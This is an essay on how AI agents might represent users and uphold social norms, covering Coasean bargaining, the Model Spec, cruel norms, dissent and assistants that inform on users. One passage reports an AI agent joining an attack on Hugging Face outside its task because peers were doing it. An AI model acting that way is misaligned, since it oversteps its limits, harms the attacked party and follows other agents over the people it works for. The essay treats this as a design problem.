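If assistants loyal to their users collectively produce bad results, the users may only need a better way to make deals with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) argues that AI agents could make bargaining cheap and easy enough for this. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

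Suppose residents have the right to stop a factory from increasing its emissions. The factory would gain $1 million from the increase, and each of 10,000 residents would suffer harm worth $60. If the factory paid each resident $80, everyone would be better off. But if reaching an agreement with each resident takes $50 of effort, the harm and effort total $1.1 million, and no deal is worthwhile. Personal agents that cut the effort to $1 would make the deal possible. If the harm were $150 each, compensating everyone would cost the factory more than it would gain, so it would not increase its emissions.

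Krier's agents would have information that no government planner could have. One might charge diesel trucks more to use a family's street because their child has asthma, and a truck's agent could then pay or choose another route. If a neighbour went into labour, the agents could drop the charge to clear the way to hospital. Thousands of poor residents could instantly form a coalition and bargain collectively with a large company.

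Some residents might demand absurd sums. Krier suggests they could join a bargaining club, where each person privately states the least they would accept and the club makes a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. People could have equal votes, regardless of wealth, on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

Bargaining has advantages over enforcing norms. A norm usually treats people alike, however much they care about the matter, and penalizes those who disagree with it, whereas a bargain needs their consent and can compensate them. The agent also does not have to decide what the community believes, and its user can judge whether it did its job.

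In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of doing business in digital markets. In a research programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for people. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned trial in which agents will introduce people who share interests and negotiate community decisions.

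But bargaining can't entirely replace shared norms. People need to know who holds which rights before they can bargain. If the factory had a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it to stop. Somebody also has to enforce the deals. Krier relies partly on reputation systems for this, but they work only if agents refuse to deal with those who break their word. Krier notes the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later.

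Putting a price on conduct can also weaken the sense that it is wrong, as the Israeli daycare centre's fines seem to have done. The agents may not be fully loyal, since firms will choose how to design and monetise them, as Shahidi and colleagues point out. And a bargain protects only the people represented in it, so the fishers' agents could still agree to raise prices for everyone else.

### What developers' rules say about other people

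OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aimed to meet the needs of users and developers while preventing serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains why models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

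OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The update also made following social norms a default. In earlier versions, developers or users could override many defaults. If they still can, a user could tell the model to disregard some social norms.

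Users therefore still rank above third parties in one important sense, because they can give the model instructions. The limits on harm protect other people, who also get some consideration under the value of care. This falls short of community alignment because these values don't require a model to help enforce norms. They may also leave the fishing problem unsolved, because catching one extra tonne of fish does no serious harm by itself.

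In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Conflicts between a user's wishes and a small harm to someone else are often difficult. Publishing rules also does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Chassang notes that Anthropic describes the constitution of its Claude models in detail, but that it may be hard to check whether Claude applies it to every key decision.

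### Cruel and pointless norms

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can keep almost any behaviour in place, whether or not it helps the group. Suppose a custom takes 1 point from everyone who follows it and benefits nobody. If people take 4 points from anyone who breaks the custom or refuses to join in the punishment, each person does better by going along. They would all be better off without the custom, but nobody can safely be the first to abandon it. An AI that learned norms by watching punishments would learn this custom too, and might help enforce it.

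Hadfield argues that even silly rules can help a group by maintaining its system of norms. This benefit may justify an arbitrary dress code, but not a cruel practice. Levine and Muthukrishna plan to use explicit standards of fairness to judge the norms that agents adopt. One candidate is contractualism, which bases right and wrong on what the people affected could agree to.

Someone must then choose the standard, and the AI must apply it consistently. Centre for Human Progress cites a test in which four leading models changed up to 22 percent of their moral judgements when the same considerations came in a different order. Another safeguard would be to let agents enforce only norms set by courts, legislatures or juries, which people can challenge and change. That would exclude customs that survive only through fear of punishment, but not cruel laws.

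### Overlapping communities and dissent

People belong to several communities, such as a family, a workplace, a religion and a country, and the norms of these communities can conflict. Legal systems deal with this by deciding which community has authority over what. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but may not physically abuse children. Within one country, an AI could follow the legal system's division of authority. It would have more difficulty when the parties, such as a retailer and a supplier, are subject to different laws and recognise no common authority.

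AI agents that work together can also develop their own norms. Chassang quotes the reasoning of an agent that took part in an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue." A designer who wants an agent to learn from those around it must therefore specify which of them it should learn from.

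Dissenters face a different danger if AI agents enforce norms more consistently than people do. Human enforcement is patchy, which leaves room for people to break a norm they think is wrong. If 60 percent of potential partners refuse to deal with someone who holds an unpopular opinion, the chance that five in a row refuse is 8 percent. If AI agents raised the refusal rate to 95 percent, the chance would be 77 percent. Norms often change because some people defy the old ones, as when businesses served customers of every race despite local custom.

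Hadfield's agents would follow a community's institutions as they changed, which would help dissenters only after they had persuaded others. To protect dissenters earlier, developers could have agents enforce rules only against conduct that a fair process has found wrongful. The agents would then leave opinions, dress and private life alone. Minorities would also need a way to appeal and seats on the panels that agents consult. Otherwise, agents could end up applying only the majority's view.

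At Hadfield's talk, an audience member worried that institutions run with the help of AI would depend less on people, who would then lose the power to resist them. Hadfield replied that aligning AI with human institutions does not mean letting it vote or sit on juries. But she added that AI agents that own property and sign contracts might eventually want some say in how laws develop, and that people would have to decide whether to give it to them.

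### An assistant that informs on its user

Chassang suggests training agents to recognise problematic behaviour in other agents, preserve the evidence and report it to humans. An assistant that reported its own user in this way would have access to private messages, health worries and half-formed plans that no human bystander sees. People might stop confiding in it or switch to a less scrupulous product.

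Even an accurate informer would mostly accuse innocent people if the offence were rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users commit a serious offence, and the assistant reports 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly report 900 people and wrongly report 9,990, so more than nine in ten reports would be false.

But an assistant can uphold a norm without reporting anyone. The human agents who refused to cheat in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues did not expose the person who had asked them to. Professional rules similarly forbid lawyers to help with fraud but require them to keep clients' confidences, with limited exceptions for cases such as preventing serious harm. Under the same rule, the retailer's agent could turn away a supplier convicted of tax evasion. If it found that the retailer was evading tax too, it could refuse to falsify the accounts but would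 not contact the authorities.
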